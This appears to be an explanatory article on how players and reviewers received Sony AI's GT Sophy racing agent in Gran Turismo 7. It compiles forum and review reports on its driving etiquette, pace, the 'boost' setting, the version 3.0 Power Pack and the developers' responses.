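Reviewers mostly liked racing against GT Sophy. GTPlanet's *Hands-On With Gran Turismo Sophy* describes the writer's two races at Spa during the 2022 World Finals in Monaco. He expected GT Sophy to lunge down the inside at the first corner, but it waited until he made a mistake and then passed him on the straight. He called it the most fun he'd had with the series in a long time. The agent ran on a dedicated PlayStation 5, so this wasn't quite what players got three months later.

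The reviewer in Gamer Matters' *How’s It Like Racing Against “Superhuman” AI in Gran Turismo 7* tried the public trial and lost the one-on-one race by five seconds. The reviewer liked GT Sophy's awareness of the player. Built-in cars often drove into a gap the player already occupied, while GT Sophy moved aside for a much faster car and then returned to its line. This made the reviewer want to race fairly in return.

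Forum posters were more divided about the trial. A self-described moderate player said they had to defend the inside of corners as never before, while others thought the races were much the same as always. Their complaint was about the starting grid rather than the driving. Three slower GT Sophy cars started ahead of the player and one fast car, Violette, started behind, so a quick driver soon passed the three slower cars and pulled away. Some posters slowed down to bunch the cars up and watch them fight.

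Some players praise version 2.1. NASATTRACER, who started the thread *GT7 Sophy and A.I. custom Races*, found it much smoother than the built-in AI and was playing online less, because online players ram each other on purpose. Revengel, in *SOPHY 2.1 Hidden Use*, calls it a favourite offline opponent. But a poster in 05XR8's *Gran Turismo 7 Custom Race thread* complains that the cars "organize themselves" when they should all be trying to win, and recommends giving a few of them slightly better performance so that they fight through the pack.

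A likely reason is that cars brake and accelerate at the same places when they have the same policy and performance, so none gains enough on the car ahead to make a pass worth trying. This is an inference, since Sony hasn't said whether every GT Sophy car in a race uses the same network.

Reviewers also liked version 3.0. Damien O'Carroll, in *Game review*, found that the cars raced each other as well as the player, and judged the Power Pack well worth the money for anyone who wants a realistic challenge. Chaz Draycott, who tested it for GTPlanet's *Gran Turismo 7 Power Pack DLC* (2025), finished second in his first two races. Both were also reviewing a new format, with qualifying, standing starts and no retry button, so it's hard to tell how much of the excitement came from the agent. Some forum posters thought 3.0 felt like the built-in AI with a few adjustments, and one preferred the races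 he had set up himself with version 2.1.

### Did it drive cleanly?

The longest argument about the trial, in which neither side persuaded the other, was over a clip in Theufcveteran's thread. A player tried to pass on the inside of two corners, and GT Sophy turned into him both times within about five seconds. His defenders said that at least his front wheel was alongside GT Sophy at the first corner and his whole car was at the second, so any steward would have penalised GT Sophy. His critics said he had arrived late and run wide, and that GT Sophy had left him a car's width that he didn't use.

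One design choice from 2021 could help explain these hits, though this is an inference, since the shipped versions may not share it. The 2021 agent received each rival's position as a single point. When two 4.5-metre cars are almost touching nose to tail, their centres are about 4.5 metres apart. If the follower gets its nose a metre alongside, the centres are about 3.5 metres apart along the track. A driver may recognise the second case as a claim to room, but the network receives only a small change in one number.

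That doesn't explain the second hit, if the whole car was alongside. The choice of training opponents is a better explanation. The player said he was taking a later apex, which put him further from the inside kerb than usual. An agent that had practised mostly against cars that stayed close to the kerb could learn to leave only one car's width, and then hit a human who needed more.

Other players, by contrast, found that GT Sophy yielded easily. One wrote that it backed out when a human squeezed it, and approved because a sensible driver would do the same. Another said he lost to Violette at Suzuka by more than seven seconds with a time of 4:19, then won in 4:22 by holding his line in the first corner and afterwards. Violette had therefore finished in under 4:12 on a clear road, and took at least ten seconds longer when stuck behind him. After the Power Pack came out, a poster in juanffy18's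 thread *Gran Turismo 7 “Power Pack” Paid DLC Now Available* said that once ahead, a player could "park on the apex every time" and the rivals would back off.

The penalty for any collision could explain this, because it gives the agent a reason to yield even when the human is at fault. If the reward in the released game still includes that penalty, as the 2025 research baseline does, players have found the exploit that the 2021 team worried about.

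On the first day of the trial, a poster in Magog's thread *Gran Turismo Sophy* complained that GT Sophy cars swerved towards him on the straights as he drew level, then moved back. The collision penalties published in 2022 wouldn't discourage this, since they apply only to contact. The poster also disliked being bumped by a car that then displayed a smiling emoji.

Players complained about dive-bombing, a very late lunge down the inside of a corner, in the trial and complained more loudly about it in version 3.0. Posters in juanffy18's thread said that the cars tried it at almost every opportunity, and that a player could trick them into running wide. The passing bonus may be responsible, as it may have been for the 2021 agent's habit of passing too early on straights. But an ordinary overtaking attempt would also look like a lunge if the human braked earlier than the agent expected, so the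 reward isn't the only possible cause.

O'Carroll found GT Sophy 3.0 "vindictive" towards people who race poorly, and Gamer Matters wondered in 2023 whether GT Sophy could hold a grudge. The 2021 version could not, because it received no record of what a driver had done earlier in the race. Unless Sony has since added a memory, GT Sophy probably seems vindictive because it attacks whenever a driver makes a mistake, so players who make many mistakes are attacked often.

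I found the favourable reports from ordinary races at least as informative as the clips of collisions, because they cover whole races. A poster who raced version 2.0 at Spa in November 2023 called it clean but aggressive and better mannered than most people he met online, and he blamed himself for every contact. NASATTRACER complained that the built-in AI braked suddenly and gave random nudges, and said version 2.1 did neither. Players accused GT Sophy of hitting and blocking far more often than of brake-testing.

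In 2022, Sony AI quoted Takuma Miyazono as saying that GT Sophy's etiquette was improving and that racing it was almost like racing a human. Miyazono was one of the few people who had raced it more than once, but Sony chose the quotation. Sony AI's 2026 retrospective quotes Wurman admitting that it was hard to find a version confident enough to hold its line and still respectful. Players have complained both that it lacks confidence and that it lacks respect.

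### Too fast, too slow, or uneven?

In the 2023 trial, GT Sophy seems to have driven at about the same pace on all three levels. One poster worked out that at Tsukuba the player's tyres changed from soft to medium to hard between levels, while GT Sophy's stayed the same. He took this as a sign that Polyphony Digital couldn't adjust the agent. Another replied that the handicap let ordinary players stay close enough to see how it drove.

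Several people found the one-against-one version inhuman, not just fast. It could follow a tenth of a second behind another car through braking and cornering without touching it, and they asked for it to have a human reaction time. The complaint is plausible because the research version reacted quickly, and the team's tests with artificial delays suggest that a slower-reacting opponent was possible.

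Players of the next versions made the opposite complaint, that GT Sophy was too slow. The November 2023 poster saw it lift off at Spa in corners that Gr.3 race cars can take flat out. In Magog's thread, another poster timed it at 2:11.265 around Suzuka in a Porsche Cayman, compared with about 2:07 for a lap in the trial when it was following a human closely. He called it version 2.0, but he also described custom races, so he was probably driving against 2.1. Some posters were content with the slower pace, and one was impressed that Sony could scale the agent down at all.

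Much of the inconsistency seems to come from a setting called boost. Players worked out what they think it does, as one explains in NASATTRACER's thread:

| Boost | Rivals when the player is behind | Rivals when the player is ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Off | Slow down | No change |
| Weak | No change | Speed up |
| Strong | Slow down | Speed up |

A poster in Magog's thread ran ten-lap races at Suzuka in Super Formula cars. He reported that with weak boost, GT Sophy reached 300 km/h on the straights without a slipstream, compared with his own 285. With boost off, its top speed later fell below 260 at full throttle. In October 2024, another poster in the thread reported that every GT Sophy car slowed down at the same instant, spoiling a close race. A policy like the 2021 one, which only steers, accelerates and brakes, couldn't raise a car's top speed, so if these reports are right, the game itself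 was changing the cars' performance.

Players complained that in version 3.0 one or two rivals were very fast while the rest fell behind, and that difficulty varied from race to race. A Hyundai Elantra at Willow Springs became notorious. One player had out-qualified it by 0.4 seconds, but in the race it took a long corner at about 185 km/h, where he reached the limit of grip at 175 km/h.

Update 1.66 came a week after the Power Pack. Gran Turismo's *Update Details (1.66)* lists changes to the game balance and the behaviour of rival cars but gives no reason for them. GTPlanet's *Surprise Gran Turismo 7 Update Brings Bugfixes and Power Pack Rebalancing* reports that the update changed the power and weight of players' cars and made the Elantra easier to beat. In Famine's thread on that article, a player who had enjoyed the challenge said they were now four seconds a lap faster than the field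 at Trial Mountain. In juanffy18's thread, another player said they had skipped qualifying and still won twice in the slowest cars on offer, while a newcomer said they had finished sixth on the middle difficulty setting and struggled on the easiest.

A different kind of fault appeared in long races. After a player saved and resumed, rivals reportedly treated their remaining fuel as a full tank, so a car with 30 per cent left would refuel only to 30 per cent. In a wet race at the Nürburgring, rivals started on dry tyres and lost about 30 seconds at each of two unnecessary stops. Such mechanical errors suggest that ordinary game code, not the driving network, makes the pit decisions.

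### Did players mind how rarely they could meet it?

A poster in Magog's thread mocked Polyphony Digital for promoting Sophy for two years and then offering it for five weeks. Others assumed that Sophy was unfinished and only wanted the old races to stay available. A poster in the thread quoted Michael Spranger of Sony AI as saying that technical problems still prevented a wider release.

After the wider release, players' complaints shifted to the missing cars, tracks and modes. Eunos_Cosmo, in *Custom Sophy opponents in custom races*, called the feature too limited to enjoy as part of the whole game and proposed sliders for building their own GT Sophy drivers. In 05XR8's thread, a poster argued that Sony could easily support more cars. He said the unsupported F3500-B racing car was the same car as the supported F3500-A, and it drove well when players used a glitch to enter it. That is evidence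 against the idea that each car needs its own training, but it doesn't show that every unsupported car would drive as well. A poster in juanffy18's thread noticed rivals spinning and hitting barriers in Power Pack races on tracks where Custom Race doesn't offer GT Sophy.

Version 3.0 came with the Power Pack, which players had to pay for. In December 2025, a poster in 05XR8's thread said he wouldn't have bought the pack if its agent and grid starts had been available in Custom Race, and another suspected that they had been left out of Custom Race for that reason.

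### Figures and responses from the developers

Neither Sony nor Polyphony Digital appears to have published a survey of players' opinions of GT Sophy or said how many people race it. Yamauchi's figure of two million players covers the whole game, including PlayStation 4 owners, who can't race the agent. When it released version 2.1, Sony AI wrote that GT Sophy had received "strong support" from players, and Wurman said the team had gained valuable insights into game design, but they gave no numbers and didn't say what the insights were.

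In 2023, Sony AI promised to use players' social media comments, and later releases matched several of their requests. By version 2.1, players had the more equal cars, tyre wear and choice of opponents they had asked for. Sony hasn't attributed any of these changes to feedback, and the team had its own reasons to make them. In Sony AI's *From Hypothesis to Reality*, a team member says that the main challenge left after the *Nature* paper was making an agent stable enough to satisfy the whole player base.

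The 1.66 update is the clearest case of a change that came soon after complaints, though its notes don't mention them. The new Power Pack level for advanced players, due in December 2026, would suit those who found the rebalanced races too easy, but Polyphony Digital hasn't said whether their complaints prompted it.
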